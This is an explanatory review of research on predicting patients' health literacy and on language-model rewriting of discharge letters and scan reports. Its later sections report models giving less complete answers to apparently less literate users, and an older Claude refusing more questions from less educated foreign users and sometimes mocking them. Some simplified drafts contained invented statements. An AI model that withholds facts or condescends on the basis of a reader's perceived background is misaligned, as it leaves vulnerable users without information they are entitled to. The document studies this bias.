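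Some patients have written to their doctors, and a model can use those messages as further evidence. *Using natural language processing and machine learning to classify health literacy* reports estimates from 283,216 messages that 6,941 patients sent through a California health system. The c-statistics ranged from 0.61 to 0.74, so the messages gave no better result than the spine clinic's records.

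### Stereotypes and private data

An estimate from records applies a group's average to one person. A retired nurse who has public insurance and lives in a poor district shows several of the spine clinic model's signs of low literacy, and a hospital that relied on the model might send her a letter written for someone who has never heard of blood pressure. Two patients who differed only in race would get different scores. The model also uses body mass index, although the share of patients in each weight category was almost the same in both literacy groups.

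Professional notes may themselves be biased. In Bittner and colleagues' data, 16 of 62 notes about Black patients were labeled "low", compared with 47 of 404 about white patients. Bittner and colleagues could not tell whether literacy really differed or whether clinicians were more likely to write down doubts about some groups' literacy.

Stereotypes can affect how simply a language model writes. Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, gave four models invented profiles of Indian and American students and had them explain science and mathematics problems. Explanations for the most privileged and most marginalized profiles differed by up to 2.55 grade levels. Every model wrote simpler explanations for low-income students, and most did so for students with disabilities. Even among students at India's elite technology institutes, those with low incomes or from oppressed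 castes got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than their privileged peers. Admission to such an institute is strong evidence of ability and should have outweighed the rest of the profile.

Grade level doesn't show whether an explanation left anything out. These profiles described users of a tutor, but a prompt for a discharge letter can contain the same kinds of detail. A hospital that wants to avoid this effect can keep race, income and address out of the prompt, since the model doesn't need them to explain a change of dose.

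Collecting the signals also intrudes on privacy. Park and colleagues warn that typing patterns may identify a person and that a system may misjudge people with motor impairments. Users could at least refuse to have their typing recorded. A patient who gave his address and medical history to get treatment has no such choice when a hospital uses them to word a letter to him. Under Campbell and colleagues' model, the wording could depend on whether he had once consulted a doctor about his mental health. He would probably never learn this, so he could not correct a wrong estimate. An accurate estimate would intrude on his privacy just as much, and either kind, if the hospital stored it, could influence how the next clinician spoke to him.

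### When someone else reads the letter

The person who reads a letter is often not the person it concerns. Semere, Karter and colleagues (2024), in *Care Partner Engagement in Secure Messaging Between Patients With Diabetes*, studied 7,659 patients aged 50 or over who sent messages through an online portal. For 49% of them, a relative or other helper had probably written at least one message. Of those patients, 95% had no registered helper, so the clinic had no formal record that anyone else was using the account.

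The true share is probably lower than 49%. One suspect message was enough to count a patient, and in a validation test the software flagged 30% of the messages that expert readers attributed to patients themselves. Still, the patients with helpers were older and had less education. A model that estimated literacy from portal messages could measure a helper's writing instead of the patient's, and would do so most often with the patients the estimate is supposed to find.

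Carers differ in what they can pass on. An older patient interviewed for *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* could not understand the abbreviations in her test results, so her health assistant and daughter-in-law read them and told her what was abnormal. In *Perspectives of Spanish-Speaking Caregivers on Pediatric Patient Portal Use*, one caregiver checked only the child's weight and height and skipped the rest of the notes, which were in English. A letter fitted to the patient's estimated literacy could be simpler than the daughter-in-law needs and useless to the Spanish-speaking caregiver.

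The record may not even show whose literacy it describes. When a patient could not make decisions, Bittner and colleagues' annotators labeled the literacy of the person who decided for them. If a hospital adopted that rule, a son's "high" label could remain in his father's record after the father recovered and went home alone.

According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, carers more often manage portals for older adults, non-white patients and people with public insurance. The spine clinic model uses the same traits to predict limited literacy, so the patients it flags may be especially likely to have someone else read for them. A hospital that writes plainly for everyone doesn't need to know who will read what it sends, but it still needs to know which language to use.

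### Whether the text comes out at the chosen level

A correct estimate of a reader's level is useful only if the model can write to that level. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ELI-WHY* with questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote three explanations for each question, one each for people with an elementary, high school and graduate education. Paid participants then read explanations for 400 of the questions without knowing the intended level, and chose the level that seemed to fit.

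They chose the intended level about half the time, where random guessing would give one in three. They chose it 79% of the time for explanations that the researchers had picked from websites by hand. Most of GPT-4's explanations seemed to be at high school level, whatever the intended level. The explanations intended for people with elementary schooling used shorter sentences and more common words than the others, but their average readability score was still typical of high school texts. *Mind the Prompt* (2026), which tested explanations of automated task plans, found a similar match of 49.8% in a construction example.

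Joshi and colleagues also asked people at each level of education whether an explanation told them something new that connected with what they already knew. By this measure, GPT-4's explanations did about 20% worse than the hand-picked ones. The gap was widest for people with a high school or graduate education. People with only elementary schooling often found GPT-4's explanations informative. They are the group closest to readers with limited literacy, though years of schooling are only a rough guide to how well an adult reads.

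Later models separate the levels better, at least at the lower end. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models answer 98 scientific questions at five levels. The best model increased the share of unfamiliar words at every step for 80% of the questions when the levels ran from child to expert, but for only 46% when they ran from college student to senior researcher. Every model used more unfamiliar words for a teenager than for a child in at least 98% of cases. A hospital that needs one plain version and one fuller version needs widely spaced levels, like those between child and expert.

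The test also counted fewer facts in a simpler version as a success. That suits someone exploring a new scientific topic, but a patient's letter must keep its core facts at every level. In a study of 16 people, most of them from universities, 13 liked having a slider that changed the complexity of an answer. A patient portal could offer one too, so nobody would have to estimate the reader's level.

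### When an estimate is worth making

Suppose that 30 of 100 readers have limited literacy, and that an estimator correctly classifies 80% of them and 80% of the other 70. It would identify twice the share of less literate readers that Campbell and colleagues' model did. Readers it flags as having limited literacy get a plain text, and the rest get a full text with harder wording.

| Reader | Flagged, gets plain text | Not flagged, gets full text | Total |
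|---|---|---|---|
| Limited literacy | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Skilled | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The estimator flags 38 people as needing the plain text, 14 of them wrongly, and misses 6 who needed it. Although the estimator is right 80% of the time, more than a third of the readers it flags are skilled, because skilled readers outnumber the others.

How much these mistakes matter depends on the harm each one does. Let *p* be the probability that a particular reader has limited literacy. Let *F* be the harm of giving the full text to a less literate reader, and *S* the harm of giving the plain text to a skilled one. Assume that a text which suits its reader does no harm. The full text then has an expected harm of *pF*, and the plain text has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*S*. The plain text is better when

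*pF* > (1 − *p*)*S*, or equivalently *p* > *S* / (*S* + *F*).

If *F* is four times *S*, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. A flagged reader in the example has a 63% chance of limited literacy (24 out of 38), and an unflagged reader has a 10% chance (6 out of 62). Flagged readers should therefore get the plain text and unflagged readers the full text. The total harm is then 14*S* + 6*F*, or 38*S*, which is less than the 70*S* from giving everyone the plain text.

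If *F* is 20 times *S*, the threshold drops below 5%, so even unflagged readers should get the plain text. The total harm from following the estimator would then be 134*S*, compared with 70*S* from writing plainly for everyone. The two policies are equally harmful when *F* is about 9.3 times *S*, or about 7.7 times *S* with the accuracy that Campbell and colleagues achieved. These totals exclude the harm to privacy from making the estimate.

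For a discharge letter, the ratio could well be higher. A patient who misreads a changed dose may end up back in hospital, while a skilled reader loses very little by getting a plainly worded letter. The claimant with the housing letter could lose her home if she misunderstands how to appeal.

Koole and colleagues used *decision curve analysis* to compare similar policies. Acting on their model's predictions gave better results than treating every patient, or no patient, as having limited literacy. But this method counts unnecessary help as harmful. If the help were a plain letter that did skilled readers no harm, helping everyone would score best.

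If *S* is zero, the threshold is also zero, so everyone should get the plain text and no estimate is needed. The trials by Ayre and colleagues suggest that *S* may be above zero for a planning tool, but give little reason to expect the same for a letter that keeps its core facts.

The rule also assumes that the plain text does not harm less literate readers. But a model that detects signs of low literacy might leave out content, which would do those readers some harm *D*. *F* − *D* would then replace *F* in the rule. If *D* is greater than *F*, nobody should get the plain text. The simplified housing letter without the appeal deadline could be such a case, since a claimant who struggles through the harder letter might still find the date.

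## What AI plain-language rewriting does for patients' understanding

Whether a plain text is better depends on how much it helps people who read with difficulty and what everyone else loses. Researchers have measured some of this by giving people either an original document or a language model's plainer version, then asking what they understood. Most of the originals were written by doctors for other doctors, so the studies show how much plain wording improves on professional prose, but not whether fitting a text to the reader improves on a plain one.

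### Google's test on general texts

The largest of these studies is *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), which was conducted for Google. The researchers recruited 4,563 people through an online survey platform and used 31 short texts from six subject areas, including biomedical research, finance and law. They randomly assigned participants to see the original texts, versions simplified by Google's Gemini model, or both. Google had refined Gemini's prompt through hundreds of rounds of automated scoring.

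After each text, participants answered two multiple-choice questions with five options each. The researchers wrote the questions without seeing the simplified versions, so people who read those versions could lose marks if Gemini had left out a fact.

People who read the originals got 44.3% of the questions right, and people who read the simplified versions got 48.2%. The true gain could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 6.3 percentage points. Guessing alone would give 20%, so if everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, the share of answers people knew rose from about 30% to about 35%. Even with the simplified versions, readers did not know most of the answers, though they were paid volunteers who had little reason to read carefully. The gain was about the same when participants could not look back at the text.

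The gain was much larger on biomedical texts, at 14.6 points. The biggest improvement on any question, 38 points, was for a passage about a lung disease, where the rewrite changed "gas exchange is impaired" to "the lungs cannot exchange gases properly." Finance texts gained 5.5 points and legal texts 3.5. The legal texts included housing documents and contracts, so they are the closest match in these studies to the woman's letter about her housing benefit.

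### Hospital discharge letters

Studies of discharge notes have found larger effects. In *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 553 patients of Duke University's health system each read four of eight standard discharge notes, about conditions such as pneumonia and stroke, and answered four questions about each. GPT-4's plain versions raised the average score from 1.9 to 3.1 out of 4 and cut the average reading time from 324 seconds to 158. The notes were about other people, and Kumar and colleagues recruited through an online patient portal, whose users probably read better than the health system's average patient.

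For *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (2026), Bert, Rosset and colleagues in Turin invented a discharge letter for a patient with chronic lung disease and had GPT-4 rewrite it. Among 341 adults recruited through social media, the median comprehension score was 2 out of 5 with the original and 4 with the rewrite. Among 791 medical and nursing students, who took a six-point test, the medians were 3 and 4.

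The Turin software assigned letters by whether a participant's age was odd or even. That isn't random, but it is unlikely to have given one group much better readers. Dropout is a bigger concern, because about a quarter of the online participants never completed the test. But the missing scores would cancel the whole advantage only if nearly everyone who dropped out with the AI letter would have scored 0 and nearly everyone who dropped out with the original would have scored 5.

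One item in the Turin test, the date of the follow-up appointment, did not improve in either group. Bert and colleagues think both versions already stated the date clearly.

### How much the original matters

Rewriting helps most when the original is hard. In Google's study, the questions that few people got right with the original text tended to improve most. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT* reports a similar pattern for whole scan reports, based on ratings by 61 patients. AI summaries raised comprehensibility ratings by 1.19 points for simple reports and by 1.60 points for complex ones.

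AI rewriting has less to add when the original was already written for patients. *Patient-Representing Population's Perceptions of GPT-Generated Versus Standard Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* compared GPT's instructions with a hospital's usual ones. About 89% of respondents found GPT's diagnosis section easy to understand, and about 88% said the same of the standard section. The gap was wider for medication (69% against 58%), but chance could explain all the differences in a survey of this size.

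A benefits letter is somewhere in between. It is written to the claimant, but often in long sentences and official vocabulary. The modest gain on Google's legal texts may therefore be a better guide to how much rewriting would help the claimant than the large gain on Duke's clinical notes.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Much of the research on AI rewriting does not test understanding. In *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) pooled 38 studies of scan reports rewritten by language models. On a five-point scale, patients and other lay readers rated their understanding at 2.16 for the originals and 4.04 for the rewritten reports. These are self-ratings, and Alabed and colleagues warn that perceived understanding does not always match actual understanding.

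Philipp Prucker and colleagues in Munich also relied on patients' own reports of their comprehension, and didn't test whether patients could say what their scan had found. The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025) describes their trial, which alternately assigned 200 cancer patients to receive a standard CT report or a simplified one. The median reading time was seven minutes for the standard report and two for the simplified one. Patients with the simplified report had about 13 times the odds of rating their comprehension higher.

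Self-ratings can also reflect things other than wording. In *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, Seo, Yook and colleagues showed 1,000 South Korean adults explanations of treatment software for insomnia or smoking. People who read GPT-4o's versions felt they had learned more. But those versions also had clearer paragraphs and emphasized key points, while the originals appeared as unformatted text, so layout may account for some of the difference.

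In Google's study, participants' confidence rose significantly on literature and biology texts, but Guidroz and colleagues report no clear gain in correct answers on either. Such a mismatch could be dangerous in hospital care, because a patient who wrongly believes he has understood his new dose has no reason to phone the ward.

Readability formulas can't replace testing with readers either, because they can miss gains in understanding. The Turin letters scored almost the same on Gulpease, an Italian readability index, before and after rewriting (49.9 and 48.6 in the first study), yet readers of the rewritten letter had twice the median comprehension score. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a review of research on outpatient letters, includes a British study by Cork and Hopcroft with a similar result. ChatGPT lowered the letters' reading grade only from 12.4 to 11.4, but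 15 patient representatives rated their understanding of the diagnosis at 4.41 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for the original letters. A hospital that approved letters by readability score alone might have rejected both rewrites.

### Medicines, appointments and warning signs

The man with the discharge letter needs to know which pills to take and which symptoms should send him back to hospital. Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) measured these kinds of knowledge separately in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*. In random order, 48 trained patient actors each read an ordinary German discharge letter and GPT-4's version of it. They answered open questions in their own words and could look back at the letter while answering. Doctors checked the answers against a list of key items.

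| Type of information | Items fully stated, original letter | Items fully stated, GPT-4 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Appointments and other follow-up tasks | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| Lifestyle and managing the disease | 39.7% | 42.6% |
| Preventing complications | 26.7% | 29.9% |

The rewritten letter helped somewhat with complications, raising partly correct answers from 22.5% to 32.8%, but readers still missed 37% of those items altogether. The hardest items required connecting a symptom with an action, such as recognizing low blood sugar and knowing what to do about it. Most of the actors who reported their education had a university degree, and none of them was ill. Holderried and colleagues expect real patients to understand less of either letter.

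The four questions in the Duke test covered the reason for admission, what happened in hospital, the medicines and the reason for a follow-up visit. None covered when to call an ambulance, so a patient could get full marks without knowing this.

Sohn Lab's *AI-Generated Summaries Improve Patient Understanding of Radiology Reports* describes a survey in which Juan Serna and colleagues tested whether 1,815 US adults could identify the next step after a lung cancer screening result. Participants read invented results, first in the original wording and then with an AI summary. They became better at identifying the next step, especially when the result was complicated, although reading about the same result twice may also have helped. Even with the summary, some people chose the wrong next step when the result required action.

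An instruction written in short words can still be hard to follow. "If you feel shaky and sweaty, eat something sugary" is easy to read, but the patient has to remember it days later and recognize the feeling. Asking him by phone to explain the instruction in his own words, a method called teach-back, could show whether he knows what to do.

### Whether clearer results frighten people

*Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (2026) compared 803 online volunteers who read either a brain scan report or ChatGPT's simplified version of it. Average scores on a comprehension quiz were 5.61 out of 7 for the original and 5.78 for the simplified report. The study also measured anxiety, since doctors have long worried that patients who read their own results will panic. Anxiety was practically identical in the two groups, at 3.23 and 3.24 on a five-point scale.

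People who understood the report better were slightly more anxious, with a correlation of 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers call this a "paradox of clarity" and suggest that plain language can increase worry, but their experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The simplified report raised understanding by only 0.12 standard deviations, so even if the correlation were entirely causal, anxiety would have risen by about 0.02 standard deviations, which is too little for the trial to detect.

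The sample is also odd, because more than 80% of the participants reported a university degree, yet 73% had inadequate or marginal health literacy on a reading test. They earned 25 cents each, and some may have clicked through without reading. The scan was a stranger's rather than their own.

In Serna and colleagues' survey, anxiety fell after people read the summaries, even when the result was suspicious for cancer. More people also said they would wait for a scheduled appointment instead of contacting their doctor the same day. Waiting is sensible after a harmless finding, but feeling calmer about a suspicious one helps only if the patient still goes for the next test.

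### Who gains and who loses

In studies that compared groups of readers, weaker readers have usually gained more from plain-language versions. At Duke, patients who were less confident in their understanding of health information benefited more from the plain notes than other patients did. Black patients scored 0.63 points lower than white patients on the original notes, after the researchers adjusted for other factors linked to health literacy, and 0.22 points lower on the plain ones. Sohn Lab reports that the screening summaries most helped people who rated their own English and health literacy as low, although the test results were less consistent for health literacy than for English.

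In the Turin study, the AI letter raised scores by 1.67 points among people without a background in health care and by 0.46 points among those with one, after adjustment for education and other differences. Part of this gap arises because someone who already scores 3 out of 5 has less room to improve.

A plain letter can help everyone and still leave the least educated patients understanding less than others. Among Turin participants who read the AI letter, graduates scored higher than people who had left education after middle school. Among those who read the original, education made no clear difference, perhaps because almost nobody without medical training could follow it. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026), which included 800 patients, also found that better-educated readers understood more of the simplified reports.

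The table shows which of the main studies can say anything about differences between readers.

| Study | How it measured understanding | Did weaker readers gain more? | Did skilled readers lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidroz and colleagues | Test | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kumar and colleagues | Test and self-report | Yes | No loss reported |
| The ASCO Post on the Munich trial | Self-report | Not reported | Not reported |
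| Sohn Lab on the screening survey | Test and self-report | Yes, most clearly by English literacy | No loss reported |
| Bert and colleagues | Test and self-report | Yes, by health background | No, they gained too |
| Holderried and colleagues | Test | Not analyzed | Not analyzed |
| *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* | Test | Not analyzed | Not analyzed |

The best evidence on skilled readers comes from Turin. Participants with a health background did better with the AI letter, and medical and nursing students scored 0.92 points higher with it, out of 6. This suggests that *S*, the harm a plain text does to a skilled reader in the earlier calculation, is close to zero for the facts on the test.

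But these tests asked only about key facts, so they would not have shown whether readers lost other details they wanted. GPT-4 shortened the students' letter from 1,024 words to 814, and a retired nurse might have wanted something it cut. The comparison also favors the plain text, because a skilled reader's alternative was a letter to another doctor, not a well-written letter with more detail.

### Mistakes in the drafts

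A clear letter that gives the wrong dose is worse than a confusing but correct one. Across 13 studies in Alabed and colleagues' review, 7.2% of simplified scan reports contained a false, invented or missing statement. Two studies counted clinically significant errors and found them in 0.9% of reports. At that rate, a hospital that simplified 50,000 reports a year would produce about 450 with a clinically significant error.

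In the Munich trial, radiologists checked every draft before a patient saw it and found factual errors in 6%, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. Between 7% and 16% of drafts had at least one problem, depending on how much these overlapped. The patients' favorable ratings therefore apply to AI drafts that a specialist had reviewed. Alabed and colleagues doubt that most radiology departments have time for such checks.

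Discharge notes are longer than scan reports, so a model has more to leave out. In an earlier test at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, two physicians judged only 56% of GPT-4's discharge summaries entirely complete, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI makes physicians’ notes more patient friendly*. Holderried and colleagues found that GPT-4 had dropped 5 of the 72 key items from their three letters. They excluded those items from the main comparison for both versions, which could have made the AI letters look better than they were, but the overall pattern was the same when they included them.

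Most of these figures come from models that newer ones have replaced. Clinicians in Alabed and colleagues' review rated GPT-4's accuracy at 4.77 out of 5 and GPT-3.5's at 4.09, so error rates have probably continued to fall. A sender can also guard against omissions by including the original, where a relative or pharmacist could look up whatever the plain version lacks. Alabed and colleagues note that patients want to see both versions side by side.

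### Patients with letters of their own

Most participants in these studies read about an invented patient or a stranger. *Evaluating the impact of easy-to-understand patient letters after discharge* (Riemenschneider, Rettich and colleagues, 2025) studied people much more like the man with the discharge letter. Its 738 participants had just left a heart center in Dresden, and two-thirds were over 65. Everyone received the usual discharge letter, and a random half also received a plain-language letter about their own case by mail.

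Patients who got the plain letter later rated their health literacy at 11.3 out of 16 on average, against 10.5 for the others. The share with inadequate health literacy was 19.9%, compared with 29.8%. The ratings covered how easily patients felt they handle health information, and nobody tested whether they knew their medicines. The software picked ready-made passages to match the codes for each patient's diagnoses and treatments, so unlike a language model, it could not invent a sentence.

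All the highly educated patients said they had read the plain letter in detail, compared with 86% of the least educated. Research on volunteers can't detect this difference, because volunteers have agreed to read the text. Someone who finds reading tiring may put even a plain letter aside, and a claimant who did so would miss her deadline.

More trials with real patients are under way. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor-Patient Communication* (2025) describes two planned trials in German neurosurgery, AI-INFOCARE and AI-MEDTALK, with 300 patients each. Half the patients receive an AI summary of their referral or discharge document in addition to usual care. The researchers expected to publish in summer 2026, but no results seem to have appeared. The main outcome is how patients rate the conversation with their doctor. Patients also rate their own understanding,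 but only on a single five-point item, so even good results would not show that they understood more.

NYU Langone has run a randomized trial of AI-written discharge instructions. *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries* lists 61 participants and a completion date of May 2025, but its results do not seem to be public. With so few patients, the trial could detect only a large effect.

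### One plain version or a fitted one

None of the trials above compared a single plain version for all readers with versions chosen for each reader. The closest study is *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging*, in which a cancer hospital had a model write a short and a full-length plain version of the same scan reports. Radiologists and patient representatives rated both, and for lung cancer, the radiologists rated the short version higher for factual correctness and completeness. The study did not match versions to readers, so it compares two plain texts that a hospital could send to everyone.

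*Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* reports that better-educated patients understood more, and therefore calls for personalized help for different demographic groups. The remaining gap shows that some people need more help, but not that the help must be tailored to their demographic group. It might instead be a phone call, a picture or a better plain text for everyone. Alabed and colleagues suggest giving readers a short summary alongside a detailed explanation.

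The Duke study gives more support to using a single version for all patients than its design might suggest. The researchers prompted GPT-4 for "a detailed summary to give to a patient with low" health literacy, then gave the result to patients at every level. Average scores rose by more than half. A third group, given versions fitted to each patient's literacy, would show whether tailoring can raise scores further.

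## What models leave out when a reader seems less literate

Telling a model that the reader has low health literacy, as the prompt in the Duke study did, may change the content of a text as well as its wording. The model might shorten its sentences but also leave out a threshold, a risk or a reason. The best evidence that models do this comes from questions typed by users, so it applies only indirectly to patients and claimants who receive a letter.

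### Sixty health questions in different words

In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give the same medical information when people ask the same question in different ways. Two medically trained members of the team wrote 60 low-risk questions from clinical guidelines, on subjects such as vaccination, folic acid in pregnancy and bone loss after menopause. GPT-5.4 then rewrote each question in eight ways: in English or Chinese, formally or casually, and with high-literacy or low-literacy wording. The same two members approved all 480 versions. The team combined each version with three openings and three framings, one of which cited a medical authority, to make 4,320 prompts.

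The only literacy signals were the question's vocabulary and structure. For example, a question about the HPV vaccine mentioned its "mechanism of immune protection" in one high-literacy version and how the shot helps "protect the body" in a low-literacy version.

Xu and colleagues gave the prompts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B, with no other instructions. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the answers against a checklist for each question. The folic acid checklist, for example, included the standard dose of 0.4 mg a day, when to start taking it, and the higher dose for women at high risk.

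The main score measured omissions on a scale from 1 (fully informative) to 5 (no medical substance). Simple wording did not raise the score. An answer scored 3 instead of 2 if a vague phrase replaced something like a threshold, a timeline or a next step, leaving the reader unable to judge the situation alone.

### What the answers lost

All five models answered the questions, with almost no disclaimers. Two medically trained reviewers checked 230 answers and found no factual errors. But low-literacy wording worsened average scores on five-point scales by 0.117 points for omissions, 0.099 for completeness and 0.078 for guidance on next steps. These effects are modest, but omissions increased for all five models in both languages. Casual phrasing had almost no effect on omissions, so informality does not explain the result.

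The choice of model affected omissions more than the wording did. Llama's omission score was 0.65 points worse than GPT-5.4's, a gap more than five times the average effect of low-literacy wording. Models built for medicine were not necessarily better. Xu and colleagues tested two separately, and one of them, Llama3-Med42-8B, left out more than any of the five general models.

A few losses were also much larger than the average. For each model, Xu and colleagues compared 2,160 pairs of prompts that differed only in literacy wording. The answer to the low-literacy prompt scored at least one point worse in 16.7% to 26.1% of pairs, depending on the model, and at least two points worse in 1.25% to 3.43%.

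Some answers improved with low-literacy wording. For GPT-5.4, 510 pairs lost one point and 53 lost at least two, for a total of at least 616 points. But the average loss of 0.158 points across 2,160 pairs gives a net loss of only about 341, so other pairs must have gained at least 275 points. Rewording a question can evidently raise or lower the score, but GPT-5.4 lost about twice as many points as it gained.

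Two of GPT-5.4's answers to questions in Chinese show what readers lose. When asked about caffeine in pregnancy in high-literacy wording, the model explained that a fetus clears caffeine slowly because it has little of the enzyme that breaks it down. The low-literacy answer left this out and scored one point worse, though it still told the reader what to do. The second question asked how to choose foods with a low glycemic index, a measure of how fast a food raises blood sugar. Only the high-literacy answer gave the cutoff of 55 and explained how it relates to blood sugar after meals. The low-literacy answer scored two points worse and gave the reader no number to look for when shopping.

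### How far to trust the scores

An AI judge produced almost all of these scores. On the 230 answers that people also rated, its omission score matched theirs 82% of the time and was never more than one point away. Random errors of that size largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but a consistent bias would remain. For example, if the judge tended to rate answers with technical vocabulary as more complete than they were, it would exaggerate the effect of low-literacy wording.

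The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. Xu and colleagues meant each set of versions to express the same need for information, but some low-literacy versions are less specific. One formal question asks how a standard anxiety questionnaire, the GAD-7, is scored. A casual low-literacy version in Chinese asks how people can tell whether they worry too much and how to score such a self-check, without naming the questionnaire. A model could reasonably include fewer details of the GAD-7 in its answer to that version. People with limited health literacy also ask vague questions, so the loss still matters to them, but the vagueness may cause it rather than the model's assumption about the reader.

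Xu and colleagues also collected 300 real health questions from Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Models that left out more in the experiment also tended to leave out more when answering these questions. This supports the ranking of the models, but it doesn't show that less literate posters got worse answers. Nobody measured whether readers understood the answers or made worse decisions because of them.

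### An instruction to keep the content fixed

Xu and colleagues then repeated the whole experiment after giving the models a long instruction. Its main principle was that a user's writing style should change the wording of an answer but not the quality of its medical information. If a user seemed to have lower health literacy, the models were to explain things step by step in simpler words without omitting key facts, risks or next steps. The instruction also discouraged stock disclaimers and unexplained referrals to a doctor.

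| Model | Average omission score | Increase with low-literacy wording | Average score with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.295 | 0.158 | 2.268 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.323 | 0.150 | 2.139 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.245 | 0.090 | 2.117 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.159 | 0.097 | 2.213 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.947 | 0.100 | 2.883 |

The instruction lowered the omission score by about 8% for Claude, 6% for Qwen, and 1% to 2% for GPT-5.4 and Llama, but raised DeepSeek's by about 2.5%. Most models therefore gave somewhat fuller answers overall, but because these averages combine high-literacy and low-literacy prompts, they don't show whether the gap between the two narrowed.

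DeepSeek sometimes added useful advice while dropping other information. In one answer about hives, it added symptoms that call for emergency care but left out how the allergic reaction works. In another, about osteoporosis, it added next steps but left out the bone-density threshold used for diagnosis. The instruction may have contributed to these omissions, because it ruled out adding complex explanations of mechanisms when answering simple, low-risk questions, while some of the checklists required a mechanism. A hospital or benefits office could avoid this conflict by giving the model a list of the core facts for each letter instead of a general principle.

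### Refusals and condescension in older models

Earlier models sometimes left out the whole answer. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 3. They put a short biography of an invented user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, taken from a set of science exam questions and a set based on common misconceptions.

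On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native English speakers than when they were given no user biography. On the science questions, only Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users in general. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when it was given no user biography. The other two models showed no such increase. In one refusal, Claude wrote that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village." Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users.

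Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. The models they tested are also from 2024 and long out of date, although the researchers presented the paper at a conference in January 2026 and MIT News covered it in *Study* the following month.

Later tests found smaller effects in newer models. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put descriptions of invented users before factual questions and told the models to answer objectively. On biomedical questions, Claude 3 Sonnet was right 40.8% of the time for advanced readers and 31.0% for readers at the lowest level. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52.2% and 51.1%, too close to count as a difference. But on a set of very hard science questions, it still scored about five points lower for readers at the lowest level. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku showed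 no significant gap by reading level on any of the five question sets.

Some of the low-level readers in that test were apparently children, such as a "young student" who likes reading about famous doctors, so the models may have been reacting to age as well as literacy. Akpinar and colleagues also found that Claude 3 Sonnet often lectured users described as gullible, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lectured them much less.

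Newer models can still give non-native speakers worse answers. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, turned Chinese requests for help with writing into English versions of varying fluency and gave 5,000 of them to 34 open models. Answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale for each one-step improvement in an aspect of the request's fluency, such as organization or vocabulary. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but requests with weaker vocabulary and organization got answers with the same weaknesses. A claimant who asks her own assistant in halting English to draft an appeal might get a weaker appeal. Part of the effect may be because less fluent requests were also less developed and gave the models less to work with.

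Together with MIRA, these results suggest that refusals and condescension have become rarer, while omissions have been more persistent. The comparison is loose because MIRA varied the wording of questions instead of describing the user, and all its questions were low-risk.

### When a record or prompt describes the reader

The man with the discharge letter asked no question, so his phrasing could not have affected what the model wrote. But the model may have had a description of him. Bittner and colleagues give the example of a hospital note reporting that a patient "doesn't understand the importance of taking his medication regularly." If a hospital gives the full record to a model that drafts letters, such a sentence becomes a signal of the patient's literacy, and the model could simplify the letter without anyone asking it to.

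A description of the reader in the prompt is enough to change a model's wording. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 play a physician giving a patient a diagnosis, and told them the patient's age, sex, region and education. Claude wrote at about a grade 6.8 reading level for patients with a high school diploma or less and at about grade 12.1 for patients with a medical degree. GPT-4o wrote at about grades 8.3 and 11.2 for the same two groups.

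Age accounts for part of this gap. A fifth of the prompts in the lowest education group described children, and both models wrote their simplest texts for children. The texts became simpler again for older patients, so the man's age alone might get him plainer wording. He needs plainer wording, provided the facts stay the same. Yao and colleagues measured readability and empathy but did not count facts.

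A model may change its response less when a prompt describes someone else than when it describes the person the model is addressing. Gupta and colleagues found that the effect of a student's disability on explanations nearly doubled when the prompt was written as if by the student instead of the student's teacher. A letter-drafting prompt is closer to the teacher version, since it describes a third person.

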